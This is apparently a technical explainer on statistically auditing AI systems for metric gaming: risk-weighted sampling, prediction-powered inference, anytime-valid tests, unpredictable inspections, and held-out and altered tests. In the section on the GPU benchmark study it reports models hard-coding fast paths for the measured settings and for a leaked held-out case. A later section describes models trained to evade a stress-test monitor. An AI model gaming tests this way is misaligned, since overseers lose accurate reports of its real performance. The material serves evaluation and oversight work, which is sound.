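The half-and-half design finds more than twice as many errors as the simple random sample, but it measures overall accuracy less precisely because only 200 of its reviews go to the group that contains 90% of the decisions. It therefore suits a team that wants examples of gaming to study better than a team that wants to check a published accuracy figure. The most precise way to estimate accuracy is to allocate reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts, but in this example that is barely more precise than allocating them in proportion to size alone.

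Risk-weighted samples also need a correction. Of the 400 cases in the half-and-half design, 140 are wrong, and a naive count would put accuracy at 65%. The remedy is to weight each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $y_i$ is 1 when decision $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection, and $N$ is the number of decisions, the estimated error rate is

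$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Decision $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and then contributes $y_i/\pi_i$, so its average contribution is $y_i$ whatever the value of $\pi_i$, and the estimate is unbiased. In the example, reviewers drew each suspicious case with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 1/45. The 120 errors they found among the suspicious cases therefore count as 600, and the 20 among the others count as 900. The total of 1,500 errors gives the correct accuracy of 85%.

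The weights can also magnify bad luck in sampling. Five extra errors among the ordinary cases would count as 225 errors and lower the estimated accuracy by more than two points. If a case had only a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, a single error there would lower the estimate by ten points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum chance of review for every case. Weighting cannot correct for cases that have no chance of being reviewed. A team that reviewed only the suspicious cases and assumed the rest were correct would count 600 errors and report an accuracy of 94%, which would seem to confirm the operator's 95%.

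Financial auditors have long sampled in this way, because mistakes in large transactions matter more. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the usual practice of making an account's chance of selection proportional to its reported value, which is the most it could be overstated by. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend this practice to auditors with an AI system that predicts which transactions are misstated. If the predictions have proved reliable, an auditor can use them to choose which transactions to review. If their reliability is unknown, the auditor can use them only to adjust the estimate, with a method that phases them out if they turn out to be uninformative. This is a sensible rule for any monitor's suspicion scores, since a new system may game its metric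 in a way that is new to the monitor.

### Passed, top-scoring and confident cases

It is tempting to spend reviews on the decisions that failed, or on those the system was unsure of. Gaming raises scores, however, so it mostly ends up among the passes. Here is how the metric and the reviewers judged the 400 random decisions:

| | Reviewers: right | Reviewers: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: pass | 336 | 44 | 380 |
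| Metric: fail | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Of the metric's 48 mistakes, 44 were wrong decisions that passed and 4 were correct decisions that failed. If these proportions hold for all 10,000 decisions, about 100 of the 500 failures were correct and about 1,100 of the passes were wrong. A team that reviewed only the failures would find the 100 correct decisions and raise the reported accuracy from 95% to 96%, but it would miss the 1,100 wrong ones.

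The highest-scoring outputs deserve extra review when the system chose its outputs by score, because this selection can favour outputs that the grader overrates, as in Wahi's toy model. Confident answers need a reserved share of the review because a threshold like *Sem-Detect*'s exempts them from routine checks.

A simple random sample contains too few top-scoring decisions to measure their accuracy well. Of the 400 reviewed decisions, only about 20 would come from the top-scoring 5%. If 17 of those 20 were right, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether top-scoring decisions were better or worse than the rest. Reserving 80 reviews for this group would roughly halve the margin, and the weights described above would keep the extra reviews from distorting the overall figure.

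Uncertainty among LLM judges is a poor guide to which cases need human review. Gao, Hu and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases scored by three judges and compared ways of selecting cases for human labeling. Selecting cases where the judges were undecided on average did about as well as selecting at random, and selecting cases where they disagreed with one another did markedly worse. The best rule was to select a case more often when the human verdict was hard to predict, as estimated from earlier reviews. It needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same precision. The ranking could differ with real judges, but the modest gain suggests that a team loses little by drawing most of its sample at random and reserving a fixed share for passing cases with the highest scores and confidence.

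### Letting the metric's scores help

The reviewers in the example used 400 verdicts and ignored the metric's scores on the other 9,600 decisions. Those scores are biased, but they still carry information about which decisions are right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use them without inheriting the bias. Let $f$ be the metric's verdict and $Y$ the human one, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is the metric's mean over the $N$ unreviewed cases, minus the mean gap between metric and human in the $n$ reviewed ones:

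$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big).$$

In the example, the metric's mean is 95%. The sample contains 44 false passes and 4 false failures, so the mean gap is $(44-4)/400 = 10\%$ and the estimate is again 85%. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. It is correct on average no matter how biased the metric is, because the random sample measures the bias.

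The aim is a smaller standard error, which is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

With thousands of unreviewed cases, the term on the right is tiny, so the gain in precision depends mainly on how the variance of the gap $f - Y$ compares with the variance of $Y$. The gap is 1 for a false pass, −1 for a false failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $48/400 - 0.1^2 = 0.11$. The variance of the human verdicts is only slightly higher, at 0.1275, so the standard error falls only from 1.8 points to 1.7.

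The saving would be larger if the same 48 disagreements had occurred in a system that was right half the time. The human verdicts would then have a variance of 0.25, and the standard error would fall from 2.5 points to 1.7, as much as if the number of reviews had doubled. The saving would be larger still if the judge rated every output exactly ten points too high, because a constant gap has no variance and a handful of reviews would reveal it.

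In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) give the rule of thumb that the share of human labels a metric saves is about the square of the correlation between metric and human scores. This assumes that there are plenty of unreviewed cases and that the metric is multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance, so that a weak metric counts for less. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels and one of 0.5 saves 25%. In the example, the correlation is 0.42, which saves about 17%. With a pass/fail metric, this weighting gives the same precision as a proportional sample stratified by the metric's verdict, so a team can get the full benefit by reviewing 380 passes and 20 failures.

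The correlation between a real judge's predictions and human labels can be low. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. If the two outcomes were equally common, that would be a correlation of 0.37 and would save about 13% of the human labels. Gaming lowers the correlation further because it produces more bad outputs that score well, so human labels are hardest to replace for the systems that most need checking.

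Even so, correcting a metric is much safer than using it uncorrected. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested their method on six collections of human-rated machine translations. They hid most of the ratings and estimated the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems. The 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the same scores with some human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

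Their results also support judging both systems on the same inputs. When only human ratings were used, separate inputs raised the variance by 16% to 181%, depending on the collection. A developer who wants to know whether an update improved a system should have reviewers judge the old and new versions on the same cases.

The method requires that the reviewed and unreviewed cases come from the same population and that the metric be independent of the reviewed cases. If an optimiser has tuned the judge or the system on the reviewed cases, the gap there will be smaller than elsewhere and the corrected accuracy will be too high. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found in simulations that, with few human labels, the usual test could reject true claims more often than its nominal 5%. They offer an alternative that randomly flips the signs of the differences, but it requires those differences to be symmetric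 about their mean.

### Looking at the results before the review is finished

Reviewers usually check the running total before the last case, and a team under pressure will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. The interval of 81.5% to 88.5% is valid only if the team decided on 400 reviews in advance. If a test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim when run once, running it at five equally spaced points and stopping at the first rejection raises that chance to about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with constant checking and no limit on the number of reviews, the test is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

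They treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every review by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the observed verdict if the system is worse than claimed, and that of the same verdict if the claim is true. To test the reported 95% against a suspected 85%, the stake after $t$ reviews is

$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{P(y_k \mid \text{accuracy } 85\%)}{P(y_k \mid \text{accuracy } 95\%)}.$$

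A right decision multiplies the stake by $0.85/0.95 \approx 0.895$, and a wrong one by $0.15/0.05 = 3$. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is $0.95 \times 0.895 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1$, so no stopping rule can give the auditor an expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every case and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim.

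Five errors in the first 30 reviews would bring the stake to 15. If the next decision is also wrong, the stake rises to 45 and the audit can end after 31 reviews instead of 400. With a true accuracy of 85%, the stake reaches 20 after about 43 reviews, though luck could make this much shorter or longer. Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. At a true accuracy of 90%, reaching 20 would take around 300 reviews, and at 92% the stake tends to shrink even though the claim is still false. Zhou and colleagues therefore also describe versions that adjust the suspected accuracy as results come in.

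They themselves use these bets to look for weak spots. They test the claim that the system meets a minimum standard in every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor may pick whichever group looks worst next. Because the claim covers all groups, a run of failures in hand-picked ones is valid evidence against it, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. But the auditor can't estimate average accuracy from a hand-picked sample. And finding no weak spot shows that the system meets the standard only if the auditor's strategy would have found one if it existed.

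Thirty-one reviews can refute a claim of 95%, but they leave the true figure very uncertain. To let a team check the estimate as reviews come in, statisticians use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must all hold at once. In the simulation by Gao, Hu and colleagues, with about 2,000 human labels, the ordinary interval was 3.4 points wide and the confidence sequence interval was 5.4 points wide.

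Combining such sequences with the metric's scores and choosing cases flexibly can offset some of the extra labeling they require. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan, though recent extensions let earlier results influence which cases people label next. *CELEUS* (2026) also combines adaptive selection and predicted scores with intervals that allow stopping at any time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method of Gao, Hu and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to ten points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The team can use everything it has seen so far to select cases, as long as it fixes each case's chance of review before anyone knows the human verdict on that case.

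### Keeping the selection unpredictable

All these calculations assume that the system treats reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike. An operator who knows that reviewers always take the first 400 decisions of the month can have staff check those by hand, and the sample will then no longer show how accurate the system is on the rest.

Game theorists have studied how to schedule limited inspections since the Cold War, when inspectors were verifying arms treaties. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and faces someone who can count them. Once the inspections run out, that person can violate freely in every remaining period. The inspector should therefore randomise, to keep a chance of having an inspection left for later. With one inspection for two periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the best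 plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third. If the inspector can commit to such a schedule and make it known, the other side does best to comply as long as inspections remain. A monthly quota for reviewing an AI system's decisions creates the same weakness once it is visibly used up. Giving every decision an independent chance of review avoids the problem, because past reviews then can't be used to predict future ones.

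Unpredictable reviews can also deter gaming, if being caught costs enough. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, allow for inspections that miss some violations. Let $q$ be the probability of review, $\lambda$ the probability that a review detects the gaming, $G$ the gain from gaming and $F$ the fine. Someone who is caught pays the fine and also loses the gain, so the full penalty is $F + G$, and gaming stops paying when

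$$q \times \lambda \times (F + G) > G.$$

With 400 reviews for 10,000 decisions, $q$ is 4%. If reviewers detect 80% of the gaming they see, the penalty must be more than 31 times the gain from one gamed decision to deter gaming. Raising the review rate to 20% for suspicious cases, as in the half-and-half sample, reduces the required penalty for those cases to just over six times the gain. Habitual gaming is easier to deter if the operator loses the whole contract after one detection, because an operator who games 100 decisions at the 4% rate has about a 96% chance of being caught at least once.

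Higher penalties don't always reduce gaming. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors cite the political scientist George Tsebelis's argument that in a standard inspection game, a heavier penalty leaves the rate of violations unchanged because inspectors respond by inspecting less. A team can avoid this by committing to its review rate in advance. False accusations also weaken deterrence. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that jointly train a model without sharing their data and earn rewards according to a metric. In its analysis, a large enough penalty deters harmful gaming only if gaming is more likely to be penalised than honest conduct. A very high penalty can also discourage useful cooperation, such as sharing calibration data.

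The deterrence condition suits a developer paid by benchmark results, or an operator whose contract depends on reported accuracy, because they can learn the review rate, value the gain and suffer the loss. If reviewers catch a deployed model with fixed weights gaming its metrics, its operator may lose money, but the model itself stays the same unless somebody retrains it, replaces it or rewrites its prompt. A warning in the prompt that reviewers check some decisions might change the model's behaviour, but only an experiment can show whether it does, and the size of the fine in the inequality doesn't help predict the result.

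In one version of Kolokoltsov and colleagues' game, people copy whichever behaviour has recently brought higher payoffs instead of calculating what to do, so violations spread when they are profitable and die out when they are not. Training and selection resemble this process if the reviewers' verdicts count towards the score. The relevant penalty is then the loss of score, and a fine paid by the company has no effect unless the developers respond to it.

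The choice of which decisions to review should be unpredictable, whether or not the prospect of review deters the model. If reviewed cases share a recognisable feature, such as a special file name or an unusually tidy request, optimisation can produce a system that does good work on those cases and games the rest. The simplest protection is to record all the decisions first and draw the sample afterwards.

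## Held-out and altered tests

A system that does well only on the cases reviewers look at can also do well only on the cases in a fixed test. Evaluators can check for this with held-out and altered tests, which need little human review. A held-out test scores the system on cases that nobody used to optimise it. An altered test changes something that should not affect the score, such as the layout of an answer, to see whether the score changes.

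### A search for faster programs

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports a held-out test of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, that were speeding up programs for Apple's graphics processors. The programs covered 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each run began with a correct but slow program. In every round, the model saw the best program so far, with detailed measurements, and proposed a new version. The test software ran the proposal on a few settings of the task, usually three, such as different input sizes. It averaged the speeds, scored the proposal zero if any output was wrong, and kept it only if it beat the best score so far.

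After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a setting held out from the search. No prompt encouraged the models to cheat, and the cryptographic task descriptions required the programs to work for any setting.

The 65 runs produced 53 wins, meaning programs at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. Of these, 16 (30%) did not transfer to the held-out setting, where they gave wrong output or were less than 5% faster. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, and all the runs used one type of chip.

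Claude Opus 4.7's program for the sumcheck task is the clearest case. Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs, and the program has to multiply entries from $d$ tables, where $d$ is a number it reads at the start. Every measured setting had $d = 2$. In the fourth round, the model added an `if (d == 2u)` branch with hand-optimised code for two tables, and left slower general code for any other number. It described this as "the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The new version scored higher, so the loop kept it.

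The final program ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings. It ran at 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out setting, which had $d = 3$ and a different number system. The task description prohibited replacing settings with fixed constants, but the program technically complied because it read $d$ from memory before checking whether it was 2.

The speedup at $d = 2$ was real and would benefit anyone who uses only that value. It counts as gaming because the goal was a program that is fast in general. GPT-5.5 showed that this was possible by writing a version of sumcheck that was 10.1 times as fast on the measured settings and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one.

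When Gallego repeated the Opus run, the new program was 5.3 times as fast on the measured settings and again about 0.89 times as fast on the held-out one. This time the model had rewritten multiplication only for the number system used in the measured settings. The program had no branch for $d = 2$, so anyone looking for the original trick would have missed the new one.

### Why the gains failed to transfer

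Gallego sorted the failures by cause and added four programs that passed the held-out test only after its content had leaked. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| Cause | Programs | Example: measured speed | Example: held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the measured settings only | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code that no measured setting ran | 2 | 36.5 | wrong output |
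| A method that suits only the measured data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement (benign) | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Special code for a leaked held-out setting | 4 (passed) | 10.4 | 15.7 |

Most of the nine narrowly tuned programs contained a branch like the one in sumcheck. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids of size 256 "since the benchmark sizes are already known". The subtlest of the nine, written by Claude Opus 4.7, had no such branch. It sped up a multiplication routine by giving each thread its own small lookup tables. The measured settings used the routine three times per thread and ran 2.10 times as fast as before. The held-out setting used it 15 times, so the tables no longer fitted in the processor's registers, and the program ran at 0.34 times its original speed. That setting did not appear anywhere in the model's ten rounds of reasoning.

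All nine programs gave correct output on the held-out setting, but eight were slower there than the starting program. A held-out test that checked only correctness would have passed all nine. Held-out tests need to measure whatever the system was optimised for, in this case speed.

The two programs with wrong code look more like honest errors. Gemini's program had one constant off by 5 in about 9 billion, in code for a number system that the measured settings didn't use. The mistake earned no points, but the loop couldn't catch it. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its gain transferred, with speeds of 46.0 and 27.2.

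The three programs whose methods suited only the measured data are closer to ordinary overfitting. One task was to sort points into buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly, but the held-out data put about 38% of the traffic into a single bucket, so Gemini's method had to process most of the points one at a time. In the two benign cases, the held-out setting was already running at the hardware's limit before the search began, so no program could have run noticeably faster.

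The 30% therefore doesn't measure how often programs gamed the test, because it includes benign failures and leaves out the four programs that exploited the leak. Sorting the programs by cause is also partly a matter of judgement. Claude Fable 5 assigned the causes using a fixed set of rules and cited the responsible code each time. A second AI grader that couldn't see its verdicts agreed on 15 of 21 programs (a kappa of 0.62). They agreed on 18 when the question was simply whether a case was gamed or benign.

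### When the held-out case leaks

The descriptions of three cryptographic tasks accidentally named the held-out setting, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for it. Gemini labelled its code "SHAKE128 Fast Path", after the hash function in that setting. These programs passed the test easily, but their results are weak evidence of how they would handle a setting the model had not been told about.

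Gallego then ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed from it. Four of the nine programs written from the original descriptions had special code for the held-out setting, and none of those four model-task pairs produced such code when the setting was removed. This is good evidence that the leak caused the special code.

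The effect on the test results is less clear. Seven of nine programs passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. Gallego emphasises a task called Kyber, where GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the leak, and concludes that the leak had hidden a failure. But that comparison rests on one run with the leak and one without, and the other two models failed the same task with the leak and passed without it.

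Keeping a setting secret also doesn't help if a model can guess it. With the leak removed, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for a 32-byte hash in another task, because 32 bytes is a standard length. It had optimised the other lengths too, so the gain was genuine. Gallego recommends choosing held-out values that aren't obvious. Grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed two of the narrowly tuned programs only because the models had planned for powers of two, and neither size is one.

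### How reuse wears out a test

Gallego used each held-out setting once, after the search had ended. If the loop had received the result after every round, the held-out setting would have become another setting the search could optimize for. The harm from reusing a held-out setting depends on how much information the results reveal.

Let $N$ be the number of randomly drawn test cases and $k$ the number of bits of feedback the optimiser receives. One bit answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new version beat the old one. Let $B$ be the range of possible scores on a single case, which is 1 for pass-or-fail scoring.

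With $k$ yes-or-no answers, at most $2^k$ different sequences of feedback are possible. Each proposal depends only on the answers so far, so no more than $2^{k+1}$ different programs could ever come up, and in principle someone could list them all before drawing the test cases. For any one program on the list, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the role of luck. The chance that the program's test score exceeds its true average by more than $r$ is at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one program on the list is at most $2^{k+1}$ times that. Setting the product equal to a tolerable risk $\beta$ and solving for $r$ gives

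$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

As $k$ grows, the other terms matter less and $r$ rises in proportion to $\sqrt{k/N}$. For a pass-or-fail test with 500 cases and a 5% risk, Hoeffding's inequality gives an inflation bound of about 5.5 points for a single system that nobody adjusted to the test. The bound rises to 10 points after ten bits of feedback and 27 after a hundred. Ten times as much feedback requires roughly ten times as many cases for the same guarantee.

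A test becomes unreliable much faster when it reports detailed results than when it gives yes-or-no answers. Gallego's loop reported three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, or as many as 1,920 bits in ten rounds. To guarantee that a score is accurate to within a tenth of its range, an evaluator would need about 530 cases if the loop revealed one bit per round, and about 67,000 if it revealed the full figures. The loop had three cases, too few to guarantee anything useful about the accuracy of its scores.

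The formula gives an upper bound, and an optimiser may stay far below it. But Gallego also proves that inflation can grow at this rate. Suppose that cases come from $m$ equally common groups, and that a program can recognise the groups and do better on one at the cost of doing equally worse on another. The optimiser pairs off the groups and uses one question per pair to find out which group to favour to raise the score. The answer shows which group happens to have more cases in this test. After $m/2$ questions, the optimiser can build a program that favours the larger group in every pair.

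That program is no better than before on average, because the groups are equally common outside the test. Within the test, chance makes the two groups in a pair differ by roughly $\sqrt{N/m}$ cases. Adding up these $m/2$ differences and dividing by $N$ gives an inflation proportional to $\sqrt{m/N}$. The optimiser used $k = m/2$ yes-or-no answers, so the inflation is also proportional to $\sqrt{k/N}$. In Gallego's simulation with 48 cases and 12 groups, six answers were enough to add about 14 points on a 100-point scale, if the program could trade performance between groups as far as the scale allows.

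A test set can be used more than once, but it becomes less useful each time a result influences a decision. A developer who tries ten versions on the held-out cases and releases the best has used those cases for selection, even if no version was trained on them. It helps to report results coarsely, reserve one set of cases for the final decision, and replace a set once people have consulted it often.

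Drawing held-out values from a wide range also helps. Gallego proves that a program gains almost nothing from special code for particular values if the test draws from a very large range in which no single value is likely. The proof doesn't cover programs that divide the range into a few broad bands, or that exploit the statistics of the data as the bucket-sorting programs did.

### New cases of the same kind

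Evaluators can avoid reusing cases by drawing new ones each time, but developers will still learn what sort of case to expect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who trains a model to score well. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator keeps the tasks private and picks from them at random, the developer does best to prepare for every task it believes could be on the test, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

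This advantage fades as the developer sees more tests. If the evaluator reveals $n$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, always drawn in the same way, and $M$ tasks matter in total, then the upper bound on the loss to society grows in proportion to

$$\frac{nt}{nt + M}.$$

With 400 tasks that matter and 20 revealed per round, the bound reaches half of its maximum after 20 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows this down but makes each score noisier. In the model, the more lasting remedy is for the evaluator to keep adding kinds of task that it has neglected. New questions on the same narrow range of subjects would not change the developer's incentive.

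Truong and colleagues checked these predictions in a simulation built from 48 AI systems' results on a multiple-choice benchmark. The simulation shows how the incentives work if developers behave as the model assumes, but it is not evidence of how real developers respond. A drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't inspect them for the kind of faults that OpenAI's engineers found in public coding benchmarks.

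### Changing what should not matter

Held-out cases don't reveal a trick that works equally well on every case. The two *INFERENCEBENCH* servers that sent a blank space before starting work would have seemed just as fast on new prompts. A small change to the measurement, not counting blank spaces when timing the reply, would expose them because they would lose their advantage even though the user's reply stayed the same.

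Evaluators can alter either the question or the answer. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) has a model alter the question, either by rewording a question about a passage, for example by changing active sentences to passive, or by reordering the independent facts in a logic puzzle. A separate check then decides whether two versions of a passage question ask for exactly the same answer. Without such a check, a lower score might only mean that the new question is harder.

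If a system scores lower on reworded questions, its answers have got worse, though the reason may be unclear. When evaluators alter the system's answers instead, the system does not run again, so any change in the score comes from the grader. Altering answers is therefore the more direct way to test whether a grader rewards something it shouldn't.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use altered answers to monitor language models during training against an LLM judge. Their test starts with an answer $y$ that the judge has given a score $J(y)$. Software makes five versions with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the length within 5%. It makes another five that keep the layout but paraphrase the text or extract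 its main points. Two automated checks compare each version with the original, one for similarity of meaning and one for whether each text implies the other. The judge then scores the versions, which gives two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = J(y) - \text{average score with altered format},$$
$$\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = J(y) - \text{average score with altered content}.$$

A large $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ means that the answer loses points when its layout changes. The test combines the two differences into a ratio, in which $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero:

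$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}.$$

It flags the answer if $G$ is above a threshold, which Akter and colleagues set at 0.6 because that gave the best balance of precision and recall on human-labelled cases. In their example of an honest improvement, $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0.08 and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35 and the answer passes.

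The paper says that $G$ always lies between 0 and 1, but its own example of gaming breaks this rule. There a repetitive answer full of bullet points gets 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people, with $\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = 0.31$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = -0.12$. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the ratio is

$$G = \frac{0.31}{0.31 - 0.12} \approx 1.63.$$

To bring this down to 1, $\epsilon$ would have to be 0.12, which is a large correction to a denominator of 0.19. The formula stays in range only if neither difference is negative, but $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is negative whenever the judge prefers the altered text, which can easily happen.

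The test still gives the right result in this example, since 1.63 is above 0.6, but slightly different numbers would reverse it. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ were 0.10 and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ still −0.12, $G$ would be −5 and the answer would pass, although its layout still adds a tenth of a point. $G$ can take almost any value when the two differences nearly cancel like this. If the differences were −0.05 and −0.02, $G$ would be 0.71 and the test would flag an answer whose layout lowered its score.

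The paper's mathematical guarantee has the same weakness. Under it, if $G$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the judge's score exceeds the human score by at least $\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$, minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for faulty alterations. For the bullet-point answer, the bound is $1.5 \times (-0.12) - 0.15 = -0.33$, which is negative and so doesn't show that the judge's score is higher than the human score.

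Anyone using the test should look at the two differences separately before calculating a ratio. One repair is to replace negative differences with zero and require a minimum $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ before flagging an answer. That would give the bullet-point answer a $G$ of 1. But it would change which answers the test flags, so someone would have to measure the threshold and the published precision and recall again.

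It also matters whether a test adds a feature or removes it. In one experiment, Akter and colleagues report that adding bullet points and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, and they take this as a sign of exploitation. The increase shows that the judge gives higher scores for such formatting, but to show that an answer benefited from it, they would have to remove the formatting and see the score fall.

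$\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ should measure how much the score depends on the answer's content, but the content versions are paraphrases, which keep the same content if they pass the checks. A good judge would give them the same score as the original, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ would be about zero and even a trivial preference for the original layout would push $G$ close to 1. Deleting an important fact or introducing an error would better test whether the judge's score depends on content.

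### How well the stress test works

Akter and colleagues tested their monitor on 1,200 cases, each labelled by three people. The cases came from models trained on four tasks, including summarising posts and writing long answers with citations. The monitor combines the stress test with two other checks, which measure whether the reasoning is valid and how well the judge agrees with people. They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. People identified gaming in about 17% of cases, or roughly 205, so the monitor would catch about 161 of these, miss about 44 and wrongly flag about 56 honest answers.

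These figures are probably a little too high. The table presents them as the overall result, but they are identical to the figures for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, and the average must be lower because the other seven scored lower. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the same 1,200 cases. In its ablation, removing the stress test lowers precision to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%, so most of the method's performance comes from the other checks.

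The monitor becomes less accurate when a system adapts to it. In one experiment, researchers gave models a description of the stress test during training and told them to keep gaming the judge while holding their scores steady under the test's alterations. Precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. Even that precision depends on gaming being fairly common. At the main sample's 17% rate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 54%. Combining all the checks with a judge prompted to resist gaming worked better, with 78.1% precision and 74.3% recall against models trained to evade the whole set.

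Changing the layout also rarely exposes gaming that doesn't depend on layout. The stress test caught 76.4% of cases that depended on format, but only 14.2% of confident fabrications, 11.7% of answers that flattered the user's opinion and 18.3% of invented citations. A careless judge will be as impressed by an invented citation in a paragraph as by one in a bullet point. Evaluators would need a different alteration for each weakness, such as replacing each citation with a real but irrelevant one, and they can only test for weaknesses they have thought of.

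The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for agents trained in games and simulated physics. It describes an altered test for these agents too, in which a slight change to the physics should remove any reward that came from a bug in the simulator. But the precision and recall figures come from six detectors that look for unusual behaviour or compare the reward with the agent's true performance, so they are not evidence for altered tests.

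### Tracking the judge against people

Tracking the correlation between judge and human scores caught 67% to 71% of the fabrications, flattery and invented citations that the stress test mostly missed. Akter and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, with either GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the fixed judge, and compared the judge's scores with human scores at ten checkpoints during training. The correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for GPT-4 and from 0.79 to 0.58 for Llama. The monitor raises an alarm when the fall is more than two standard deviations larger than usual, which happened at the fourth checkpoint for GPT-4 and the third for Llama. Across all the experiments, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

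The procedure needs more human work than the paper suggests. According to the paper, the monitor needs no further human labels after an initial calibration, but measuring how well a judge agrees with people on new answers requires people to label those answers. The published protocol sets aside the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms until the sixth, so a team that followed it would have received both warnings later than the paper reports.

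A falling correlation isn't always a sign of gaming. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ and the error has one of $e$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.84 means that $e$ is about 0.65 times $s$. If training makes the answers more alike, so that $s$ halves while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.61, as it did in the GPT-4 experiment. This would happen even if every answer had improved and none had gamed the judge. In the experiment, people later liked the answers less, so gaming is the more likely explanation, but the fall in correlation alone is not enough to show that.

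Correlation can also miss gaming entirely. If every answer uses the same trick and gains one point from it, the judge ranks the answers as before and the correlation doesn't change. The average gap between judge and human scores is therefore also worth tracking, provided both use the same scale.

### When a lower score only shows fragility

Systems often do worse on altered questions without having gamed anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

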